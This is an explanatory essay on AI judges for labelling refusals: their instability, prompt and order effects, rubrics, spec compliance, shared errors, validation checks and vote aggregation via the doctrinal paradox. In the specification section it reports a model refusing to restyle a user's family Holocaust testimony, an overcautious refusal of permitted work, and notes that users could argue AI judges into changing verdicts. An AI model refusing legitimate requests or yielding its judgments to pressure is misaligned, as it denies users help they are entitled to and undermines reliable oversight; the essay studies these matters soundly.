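### The same question twenty times

An AI judge that applies the test may give different verdicts on identical text. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how often this happens with 500 hard legal questions from U.S. appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, then asked three models 20 times which side should win each case. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero.

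| Model | Questions that received both answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The middle column overstates how often two runs would conflict. A model that gives its less common answer on 5% of runs has a 64% chance of showing both answers in 20 runs, but two single runs would differ only 9.5% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were each roughly this consistent on many questions, giving the same answer on nearly every run.

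One of the 24 questions on which all three models were unstable involved a necessity test for a restriction on commercial speech. Whether the models upheld the restriction depended on whether they found it "no more extensive than is necessary". A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers to various questions and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments or interests differently on different runs. This resembles what Endicott's account predicts for raters in close cases, though a model might also be erratic about a question that has a definite answer.

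These models date from 2024, and the results may not hold for newer ones. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tried o1 on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 14, but o1 ran at a fixed temperature of 1, so the comparison isn't quite fair. In more recent work, a temperature of zero still doesn't guarantee stability. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o Mini as its judge with zero temperature and a fixed random seed, and the scores still varied between runs.

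### Rewording and answer order

Taking the majority verdict of several runs could make an AI judge look more stable. But *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) warns that repeated calls and reworded prompts test different kinds of stability, and that a judge can gain one while losing the other. For example, an AI judge might call the refusal justified on 60% of runs when the teacher writes "recruit teenagers" and on 40% when she writes "get hold of kids". One run with each wording would give matching verdicts 48% of the time. With the majority of a very large number of runs, the judge would always approve the refusal with the first wording and always reject it with the second, so its verdicts would be perfectly repeatable but would depend entirely on the wording.

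Majority votes also magnify the judge's existing tendency. A vote of five runs is right 68% of the time if each run is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each run is right 40% of the time. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* similarly concludes that the value of consistency depends on how well the judge's verdicts match the correct ones. In its test on 120 new items, measurements of a judge's behaviour were used to choose between one call and a vote, and the chosen option worked better than the rejected one.

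*Prompting from the bench* (2025) studied rewording in a legal setting by asking a range of models about the ordinary meaning of words and systematically varying the prompts, without trying to trick the models. It argues that judges should hesitate to rely on such systems even if rewording made no difference, because a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and can't reliably indicate when its answers are uncertain is a poor guide.

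The order of the replies can also affect an AI judge's verdict. A judge that always preferred the reply on the left would give the same verdicts on repeated runs, but swapping the replies would reverse every one. Randomising the order, as Raina and colleagues did, stops this bias from favouring one prompt on average but leaves the error in each grade. For labels, asking in both orders and treating a reversal as no verdict is better. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme kept their text identical across runs, so their results don't show whether putting one party's arguments last would have helped that party.

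A judge may also change its verdict when someone argues with it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 14 tasks, measuring how often each changed its verdict under pressure and how much that rate varied between tasks. Most AI judges give one verdict and probably never receive a counterargument, so the paper describes tests without pushback as the most relevant for them. Pushback would matter if a company let users appeal, because the teacher, or another model acting for her, could then supply arguments until the judge changed its verdict.

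### Rubrics and separate criteria

A rubric sets out what a grader should look for, usually as a list of criteria with a rule for each. Two legal projects that Raina and colleagues cite support using one. GreekBarBench found that AI judges matched human experts on Greek bar exam answers only when their rubrics pointed to specific passages in expert-annotated solutions. LeMAJ split legal answers into small, separate claims and reported a better correlation with experts. Both results concern grading, so they don't show that a model would apply a proportionality test better with a checklist.

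Some projects with rubrics report very high agreement. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with requests that breach research integrity, two AI judges reached a kappa of 0.94 across 20,548 responses. Three people who used the same decision rubric on about 1,000 responses reached 0.88. Agreement between the AI judges fell to 0.85 on covert requests, which were also the ones people agreed on least. The rubric may have helped, but research integrity may also be easier to judge than how to weigh access against protection. A covert request is closer to the teacher's, which is difficult because the user may not be who she claims to be.

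Agreement can also vary greatly between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had AI judges assess replies to users with signs of psychosis on seven criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion. Overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini both had an overall kappa of 0.67 with human labels. Both were weakest on the outcome of the disputed claim, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.40, where the human annotators also agreed least. One overall figure for a proportionality form could similarly hide poor agreement on balancing if agreement on legality is good.

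AI judges and people can also agree on a grade for different reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated strongly with people's (0.84), but its reasons matched less well. It selected only 63% of the criteria for passing that a majority of the people had selected, and about a quarter of its selections were not among the majority's. The people agreed with one another closely about failures and least about borderline cases.

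Finally, the answer scale affects agreement. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B judge 140 responses to harmful requests. They agreed 95% of the time on whether the response complied, with a kappa of 0.90. But on a graded scale of refusal, they gave the same score only 41% of the time and were within one point 83% of the time. Such disagreement would be a problem if AI judges filled in Alexy's formula, where a difference of one grade can turn a justified refusal into a tie.

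### Judging against a written specification

The existing task closest to the legality step is checking a reply against a company's published rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The three judges then decided whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with the spec.

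Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%, so they had to disagree on at least 12.6%, but they disagreed on 32.5%, which means that they often objected to different responses. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements came from reading the rules differently, not from oversight. They had designed the requests to bring values into conflict, so agreement on routine requests would probably be higher.

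In one disputed case, a user asked a model to put her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into modern slang and emojis, and the model declined out of respect for the testimony. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the refusal compliant because the Model Spec lets an assistant push back, like a conscientious employee, against requests that work against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet found it non-compliant because the Model Spec allows the assistant to transform text that the user supplies. The Model Spec contains both rules, so reading it more carefully wouldn't settle the dispute, and someone at the company has to decide which rule takes priority.

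How a team combines such verdicts can matter more than which judges it chooses. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests on which all five OpenAI models had broken the rules. Among the requests that divided the models most, the share was 9.7% when the judges decided by majority vote and 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough.

Showing the judge one rule at a time avoids conflicts between rules but can remove context the judge needs. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash single statements from such documents, with examples. One OpenAI statement asks the assistant to help prevent imminent harm but to offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked replies as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to both the statement's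 wording and the judges' narrow reading of it. A judge that saw only the words "assisting extremist organisations" might likewise fail reply B, even if another clause allowed educational material. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and each statement can lose more context as the divisions become finer.

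*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's evaluation, in which the judge, GPT-5 Thinking, is given both the whole document and a short rubric for the request. The judge scores each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant only if the median is 6 or 7. Guo and Wolfe report that the rubrics improved accuracy, but give no figure. Taking the median removes some of the variation between runs, but it can't correct a misreading that occurs in all five.

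Longer rules may reduce disagreement much further. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, with decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment definition is over 300 lines long. Three people and three AI models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) read the same definitions and labelled the intent behind 392 conversations. On non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on about 118 conversations, compared with about 33 for the models. On harassment, the figures were close, at about 17 for the people and 15 for the models.

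Berlin and Swanda also compared long definitions with one-paragraph ones on ordinary chatbot conversations. Pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000 when given the one-paragraph definitions, while frontier models given the long ones disagreed on fewer than 3. Given the long definitions, the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed about ten times as often as the frontier models, so a small judge model may not be able to follow a long guideline.

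There are three reasons to be careful with these results. First, both researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Second, most of the ordinary conversations were harmless and the new exclusions removed many borderline cases from the definitions, so models could agree simply because they flagged almost nothing. Third, the team developed the definitions by revising them until AI models agreed on conversations that had divided them. It used different conversations for the final test, but the definitions were still better suited to AI readers than to people. Even so, the same method could improve a proportionality guideline at the steps where a rule can settle the matter. If the company used it for the balancing step, it would be making the value judgment itself, one case at a time, as it revised the text.

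### Shared errors

Even before AI judges, AI systems that seemed equally good could make different decisions. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained several versions of the same toxicity classifiers, changing only the random seed that sets a model's starting values. The versions were about equally accurate, yet the decision depended on the seed for roughly 30% of the texts, including some that human annotators had classified unanimously. Decisions were more arbitrary for texts about LGBTQ topics than for misogynistic or misandrist ones.

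This can happen because accuracy is an average. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can agree on every case or disagree on up to 20% of them, and with more versions the share of disputed cases can be larger. The 30% figure doesn't carry over to today's AI judges, because they are much larger models that read written instructions. But when a company replaces its AI judge with an equally accurate newer version, some users' requests will still get different labels, and no one will be able to tell those users why.

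AI judges can also make the same mistakes as one another. In the table, three hypothetical judges are each right on 80% of refusals, and only the overlap between their errors varies.

| Errors | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% | 98% |
| All three wrong on the same 15% of refusals, otherwise independent | 86% | 83% |
| Identical | 100% | 80% |

As the judges' errors overlap more, the judges agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A team that looked only at the middle column would therefore prefer the worst panel.

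Real models seem to depart from court decisions in similar ways. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each matched the appeals courts on just over half of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions. If their departures had been independent, they would have matched each other on about 50% of answers, but they matched on 79%. This doesn't prove that both were wrong, because the courts were divided too and o1's summaries may have favoured one side, but the models clearly shared some tendency that the courts did not. In *Tergek*, Mistral Medium 3.5 also predicted a violation, with and without the expert's steps, so models from two developers gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts.

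Choosing judges from different developers should reduce the overlap, but it doesn't eliminate it. Berlin and Swanda insist on it because models from one family share biases. *Lumen-bench* (2026) reports that o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave the same label in 91% of 607 cases (kappa 0.78), but warns that this doesn't rule out correlated errors. Models from the same family also don't always agree with each other most. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four models ranked AI systems on magistrate-level legal tasks. The rankings were nearly identical, but the two Gemini judges agreed with each other slightly less than one of them did with GPT-5.1. Near-identical rankings are also weak evidence that the individual grades were right, because a shared bias toward long answers, for example, could produce the same result.

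An AI judge may disagree with human raters many times over a single issue. *EJAI* (2026), a project on the environmental effects of data centres, used two AI judges, GPT-4o and Astra, to check claims in AI-written answers. Human raters had checked the same claims. Of the 18 claims that only Astra flagged, both human raters had accepted 15, and 11 of those involved the same issue about the scope of a claim. Astra may have been too strict or the raters too lenient, but either way the 15 cases represent far fewer independent disagreements. The judges were checking whether claims were faithful to their sources, so the results do not measure how well Astra applies a proportionality test.

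### Checks before replacing human raters

A team considering an AI judge should first specify what the judge will decide and how the team will use the results. Choosing between prompts may require only a correct ranking, but deciding whether a particular refusal was wrong requires accuracy on individual cases.

The basic check is whether the AI judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a good design for this. Six annotators worked in three pairs, and each pair independently labelled 30 responses that the AI judge had also labelled. Kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between the AI judge and individual people. With 90 responses, the margin of error on the human figure is about ±0.14, so the AI judge could be as good as a person or noticeably worse. It also matters that the AI judge was compared with individual people. A consensus of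 several people is less noisy than a single rater, so agreement with it would make the AI judge look better than a fair comparison would.

For a proportionality test, the team should make this comparison for each step separately, on both routine and contested requests. None of these requests should have been used to write or adjust the prompt. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested a calibrated AI judge on texts held out in this way. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, was 0.86 for whether a text was neutral and 0.79 for its political lean. The team might reasonably accept an AI judge for one step and keep people for another.

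An AI judge's stability is easy to measure. Running 200 refusals with three wordings, both reply orders and five repeats of each combination takes 6,000 judgments, which would be a lot of work for people. The team should report variation from wording, reply order and repetition separately, since a majority vote can hide one kind and worsen another.

The AI judge must also change its answer when the case changes in a way that matters. Guo and Wolfe test each rubric on invented responses that people have already labelled compliant or non-compliant. When the verdict and the label differ, they investigate whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. A proportionality team could write refusals that each fail exactly one step. One refusal could fail because a reply on the list of alternatives would protect teenagers equally well. Another could fail because it protects them slightly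 better but denies a mother information about warning signs in her son's behaviour. If an AI judge rejects both refusals but blames the same step each time, it has misapplied the test.

People should then label a random sample of the requests on which all the AI judges agreed, without seeing their answers. Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the human and AI majorities differed on intent, which is a good way to find unclear rules and careless annotators. Checking only disagreements can't uncover mistakes that people and models both made, so part of the sample should go to a better-informed panel. The sample also has to be fairly large, because if the panel finds no errors in 100 unanimous labels, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

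The team should repeat these checks whenever the developer updates the model or the company changes its policy. *MÖVE* found that GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 differed enough as judges to affect how models ranked, so results for one judge don't transfer to its replacement. A fixed set of human-labelled requests makes the checks inexpensive to repeat and lets the team see whether a sudden rise in unjustified refusals comes from the assistant or the new judge.

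The evidence for replacing human raters with AI judges is weakest at the balancing step. AI judges tend to agree with people least where people disagree among themselves, and the one direct study of proportionality reasoning found GPT-5.4's analysis of balancing shallow. AI judges could still help by flagging requests on which they disagree with each other or reverse their own decisions, and sending those to human raters.

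## Combining the answers into one preference label

A proportionality test is used to judge whether one restriction is justified, whereas a preference label records which of two replies is better. A rater who finds the teacher's refusal unjustified may still not prefer reply B, because she may have had a different alternative in mind. A project therefore needs a rule for turning step answers into A or B and, if several raters judge the same request, a rule for combining their answers. The choice of either rule can change the label even when every rater's answers stay the same.

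### From a verdict to a preference

The necessity step already compares refusing with milder replies, and the balancing step weighs only the protection that refusing adds. The simplest rule for converting the answers into a preference label therefore treats the more restrictive reply as the restriction and the other, reply B, as the alternative at both steps.

| What the rater finds | Label |
|---|---|
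| No rule authorises the refusal, or its aim is impermissible | B |
| Refusing does not help to protect teenagers | B |
| Reply B protects teenagers equally well | B |
| Reply B protects less well, but another reply on the list protects equally well | Open until the rater weighs A against B |
| Refusing protects better than reply B, but not by enough to justify the teacher's loss | B |
| Refusing protects better than reply B by enough to justify the loss | A |
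| Neither outweighs | Tie |

In the fourth row, the refusal fails the test because the company could have sent, for example, a referral to a prevention service. But the referral isn't one of the two replies, so a rater who thinks reply B would help recruiters may well choose A.

Raters should also check separately whether reply B breaks a rule. The test covers only what a reply withholds, so a reply that reprinted the group's propaganda in full would pass.

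Some projects may prefer to test each reply separately against a full answer that includes the propaganda. Both replies could pass, because refusing and explaining without the propaganda might each be justified compared with reprinting everything. The rater would then have to compare the replies directly, as in the table, to decide which is better. If both fail, the rater can use the same comparison to pick the less bad reply, but the project should also record that neither was acceptable. Otherwise, a poor reply that beat a worse one will look the same as a good reply in the training data.

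If neither reply is more restrictive, for example because both explain the same things but one is clearer, the label should follow the ordinary quality guidelines. For ties, a project can use the format in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), which defines a preference as 1 for one reply, −1 for the other, and 0 for indifference.

Another conversion rule compares two replies on an ordered list of criteria and prefers the one that does better on the first criterion where they differ. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. An AI judge labelled each answer separately. The rule then compared pairs of answers on whether they attempted the question, stayed faithful to the supplied passages, were correct and were complete, in that order.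 If the passages didn't contain the answer, only declining to answer counted as a success. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. When they rebuilt the pairs from other AI judges' labels, 91.7% of the preferences kept their direction and 1.2% reversed.

That stability is impressive, but the rule would work badly for a proportionality test. A restriction has to pass every step, and the order of the steps doesn't show how serious a failure is. If the reply that failed at a later step always won, a refusal that failed at balancing would beat a partial answer that failed at legality because of one vague word in the policy, even though the refusal might harm the user far more.

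Franzone and colleagues also found that differences in length between the preferred and rejected answers distorted what their models learned, and that adding length-balanced pairs helped substantially. Refusals are usually short, so a model trained on labelled refusals could likewise learn to favour long replies instead of learning to recognise unjustified refusals.

### When the steps and the verdict disagree

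Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the teacher's request. They agree that the refusal passes the earlier steps but differ on the last two.

| Rater | Is refusing necessary? | Does the balance favour refusing? | Is the refusal justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the project takes a vote on each step and derives the verdict from the results, the refusal passes and the label is A. If it takes a vote on the verdict itself, the refusal fails by two to one and the label is B. The labels differ even though nobody has contradicted themselves or misapplied the test.

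Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, examined it in appeal courts, where judges can count votes on the outcome or on each issue. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, retells their example of three judges in a contract case. The defendant is liable only if he had a duty not to do something and did it anyway. One majority finds that he had the duty and another finds that he did it, but only one judge finds both.

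The gap can widen with more steps. With five raters and four steps, the refusal can pass every step by four votes to one even though only one rater considers it justified, because the other four each object at a different step.

No voting rule removes the problem entirely. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss their earlier proof that no procedure can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. As List sets them out, the procedure must accept any consistent set of answers from each rater, always produce a complete and consistent group result, and give all raters equal weight. It must also decide every question by the same criterion, using only the answers to that question. Voting by step violates the last condition because it ignores the raters' own verdicts. Voting by verdict leaves the group without an answer on necessity or balancing, so its result is incomplete.

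Requiring a larger majority restores consistency, but many questions would then have no group answer. A formula in Dietrich and List (2007), *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, implies that in a test with two disputed steps, each answer, including the verdict, needs the support of more than two thirds of the raters. That means all three of three raters, or at least seven of nine.

How often the paradox occurs depends on how likely each combination of answers is. *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (Bonnefon, 2011) reports a model in which every combination of answers to two questions is equally likely. As the group grows, the probability of a paradox approaches 25%. For three raters, the same assumption gives 6 / 64, or 9%. If each rater instead says yes to each step independently with a probability of 70%, the probability of a paradox is 13% for three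 raters. It approaches 100% in very large groups, because about 70% of raters support each step but only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% support both. Real raters' answers to the two steps are probably correlated, which would make the paradox rarer.

Many labelling forms would hide the paradox. If the test stops at the first failure, Carla never answers the balancing question, and the vote on balancing is one to one. The label then depends on how the software breaks ties. Voting by step therefore requires every rater to answer every step.

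A similar problem can arise within the necessity step. One rater may think reply B protects teenagers as well as the refusal does, another may think only the referral does, and a third may think no alternative does. Two of the three find the refusal unnecessary, but only one considers reply B an adequate substitute.

### What each way of voting preserves

Voting by step preserves the group's reasons. The company can see that most raters consider refusing necessary and most consider the balance acceptable, then apply those answers to similar requests. Voting by verdict ensures that most raters agree with the label, but their reasons may be incompatible. The company can't tell from Ben's and Carla's votes for reply B whether to look for milder replies or reconsider how it values access.

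The two methods also produce different errors. Dietrich and List cite results showing that voting by step is more likely to produce a correct verdict if raters judge independently and are right more than half the time on every step. The table gives an example with three raters who are each right 80% of the time on each of two steps.

| Correct answers | Voting by step is right | Voting by verdict is right |
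|---|---|---|
| The refusal passes both steps | 80% | 70% |
| The refusal passes one step and fails the other | 91% | 93% |
| The refusal fails both steps | 99% | Over 99% |

Voting by step is much better than voting by verdict at recognising justified refusals, but slightly worse at catching unjustified ones. A company that mainly wants to find every unjustified refusal might therefore vote by verdict and accept more false alarms. The calculation assumes that each step has a correct answer, which is doubtful for balancing in close cases.

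Voting by step is easier to manipulate than voting on the verdict. Suppose Carla cares only about getting the refusal rejected. If she answers honestly, it passes. If she changes her balancing answer to no, the refusal loses that step by two to one and fails. She doesn't need to know how the others voted, because answering no to every step can never hurt her. When the vote is on the verdict, she gains nothing by lying. Dietrich and List show that if everyone cares only about the outcome, the two methods lead to the same result in equilibrium. Voting by step then has no advantage, and the recorded reasons no longer reflect what the raters think.

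They also show that voting by step is safe if raters care about getting each reason right. Paid raters who don't know one another and have no stake in the teacher's request probably have little motive to cheat, but a rater with strong views about censorship or terrorism may. Having different people answer each step would make cheating harder, since no single rater would control the verdict. It would also rule out voting by verdict, because no one would have judged the whole case.

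Someone who chooses the method after seeing the votes can manipulate the result more easily than any rater can. Kornhauser and Sager think neither method is always better. They suggest that judges discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, then hold a "metavote" on which method to use. A labelling team should choose its method before it collects any labels.

### Which method people prefer

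People don't seem to have a settled preference between the methods. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, Bonnefon (2007) described a seven-member committee to 1,092 people. The committee had to decide whether an employee was both young and trilingual, as a new position required. Four members thought she was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Participants generally found voting on the whole profile simpler, and those who did were more likely to favour it. Between 35% and 52% clearly preferred separate votes on the two requirements, depending on the version of the story. Separate votes, which would give the employee the position, were more popular when the position was desirable than when nobody wanted it.

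In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) showed 260 people the same pattern of votes twice. When the question was whether an employee was "competent and motivated", 61% accepted the result of the separate votes, but only 45% did when it was whether he was "incompetent and unmotivated". Another 244 people judged a version in which either quality was enough, and 57% accepted the result of the overall vote with the positive wording but only 44% with the negative one. Everyone saw the positive wording first, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

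Bonnefon suggests that people choose the method that avoids whichever mistake worries them more. Staff who worry about harmful answers might favour voting by step, which approves more refusals, while colleagues who worry about unhelpful assistants might favour voting by verdict. Each group could believe that its method was fairer. Raters also shouldn't have to work out the result themselves, because Bonnefon noticed while preparing his materials that many people couldn't apply separate voting correctly when asked to.

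The order of discussion also matters. Kameda (1989), in *Effects of two procedural factors on group decision-making*, had six-person mock juries discuss two civil cases. In one, the defendant was liable only if the jury found that every legal criterion was met. Juries that went through the criteria one at a time found liability more often than juries that started from the overall verdict. In the other case, where a single criterion was enough, they found liability less often. A refusal also has to meet every criterion, so a panel that discusses disputed requests step by step will probably approve more refusals than one that starts by asking who thinks the refusal was wrong.

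Discussing the criteria first may make the result easier to accept. Bonnefon reports that in Kameda's 1991 article, outvoted jurors agreed more with the final decision if their jury had deliberated this way. This is useful when panel members will have to apply the decision later, but their agreement is not evidence that the decision was right.

### What to do with the disagreement that remains

Suppose ten raters judge the teacher's request and six prefer reply B. The project can treat this result in at least five ways.

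| Treatment | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | B |
| Expert adjudication | The expert's choice |
| File of decided cases | The choice that follows from the closest decided case |
| Keeping the distribution | 60% for B |
| Discarding the item | Nothing |

**Majority vote** takes little effort, but the result depends on whom the project hired. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowd workers with screened experts on a public dataset in which two people from each group judged every pair of replies. On the 2,885 pairs where the two raters within each group agreed, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across all 10,461 pairs, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending only on how he broke ties within each group.

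Yet the two groups' labels ranked the six AI models in the dataset in the same order. A company may therefore not need to worry much about who labels if it is only comparing a few clearly different versions of its assistant. For a ranking of ten models, Jha estimates a probability of 0.86 that changing the group would move at least one of them. He expects the choice of group to affect training more, because training uses the individual labels, but he didn't test this.

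*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) suggests how often majority votes entrench a single AI judge's errors. The judge checked coding work against a list of criteria. On 80.2% of the criteria, the judge was right in most of its nine runs, and voting made its accuracy close to perfect. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. It had to reach zero because the researchers grouped the criteria by whether most of those same nine runs were right.

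**Expert adjudication** works best when the expert knows something the raters don't, such as how recruiters operate. It is less convincing for close questions of value. In Jha's data, the two experts who judged the same pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so the final label could easily depend on which expert is chosen. Companies can also prevent disagreement by hiring labellers who already agree with them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* notes that OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for selecting labellers. This is reasonable if the labels are meant to enforce company policy, but it makes high agreement among those labellers less impressive.

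AI judges aren't neutral between the crowd and the experts either, since all three that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd. The difference was about 4 to 7 percentage points on pairs where the judge gave the same answer regardless of which reply came first, and smaller across all pairs.

**A file of decided cases** works like a growing set of anchor cases, so the work of adjudicating one request can be reused for later ones. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) is the closest recent test of such a file. Its procedure found the clauses of a grading guide that divided AI judges and clarified those clauses without using any human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. The same result is likely if a company lets a model write its decided cases.

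**Keeping the distribution** preserves the four votes for refusing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts votes into a share and counts a tie as half a vote for each side. If one of the six raters who preferred reply B had called it a tie, B's share would have fallen from 60% to 55%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that the way a project aggregates disagreement determines which valid interpretations a model can still learn from. The company would still have to decide what the assistant should do, because the assistant can give the teacher only one reply.

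An AI judge can't easily supply the distribution of human answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared two methods across 120 settings. Asking a model to state the distribution predicted human disagreement better, while sampling several answers from the model predicted the majority label better. Anyone who needs both predictions may have to ask for them separately.

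**Discarding** disputed items makes the data cleaner but leaves easier cases. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters judged some pairs of replies twice. They chose the same reply again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. But the percentages imply groups of just 46 and 29 pairs, so the difference has a margin of error of about ±22 points and could be due to chance.

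Even when the discarded items are unreliable, the assistant will receive requests like them. Only 27.6% of Jha's pairs had two unanimous groups. A refusal project that kept only unanimous labels might end up with many requests for ready-to-send propaganda and hardly any from teachers.

### What random mistakes cost

A reward model is a scoring model that developers train on preference labels. In the usual design, the difference between two replies' scores represents the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 90% of raters prefer reply B to reply A, B's score should be ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20 higher than A's.

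Now suppose that careless clicks flip 20% of labels at random. Reply B keeps 80% of the votes it should get and gains 20% of those that should have gone to the refusal:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The data now show a 74% preference, and the model learns a difference of ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, less than half the correct one. Reply B still wins, but something irrelevant, such as length, can more easily outweigh its advantage.

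A flip rate of 20% is plausible. If a rater has a settled view and each of her labels has a 20% chance of being wrong, two labels for the same pair will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices at the same overall rate, although with only 75 comparisons the flip rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 31%. Some of the changed choices may also have been real changes of mind rather than errors.

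If the flip rate is known, the project can correct the result to (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.90. But it would need about six times as many labels to estimate the preference as precisely as with clean data.

Mistakes that all run in one direction are worse than random ones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply B, but a fifth of those raters choose the refusal anyway because they react to the name of a banned group. Reply B's share falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and the label reverses. If a fifth of all labels had flipped at random instead, reply B's share would have been 56%. Random flips change which reply is ahead on average only if they affect at least half the labels.

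### Why camps are not noise

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where several replies may be valid for people with different intentions. Both can produce the same totals. If 74% of raters always favour access and choose reply B, while 26% always favour caution and choose the refusal, the data show the same 74% as before, even though no rater has made a mistake. If the project then corrected for random flips, it would report 90% support for reply B and shrink the minority from 26% to 10%.

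A second round of labels would show the difference. Raters who make random mistakes at this rate would repeat their labels 68% of the time, while members of the two camps would repeat theirs every time.

Camps also shift judgements in the same direction across many requests. Random mistakes tend to cancel out across a thousand similar requests, but someone who puts caution first will favour refusing most of them. A reward model that gives each reply a single score will learn the 1.05 difference from the mixed data, though that difference describes neither camp.

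Real preference data often contain such groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets with repeated human judgments and found that disagreement was often clustered or polarised, not just a small scatter around an average. Its reward model predicts a range of scores instead of a single score, and these predictions more often had several peaks when people disagreed more.

A project can't look for camps among its raters if it stores only the final label. Jha couldn't compare groups of raters in two of the four datasets he considered, because one had a single rater per conversation and the other had only combined scores. A refusal project should keep each rater's answer to each step under a stable anonymous identifier, along with the version of the guideline and the voting rule that produced the label. If the company later changes how it counts the votes, it can recalculate the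 labels without paying anyone to judge the requests again.
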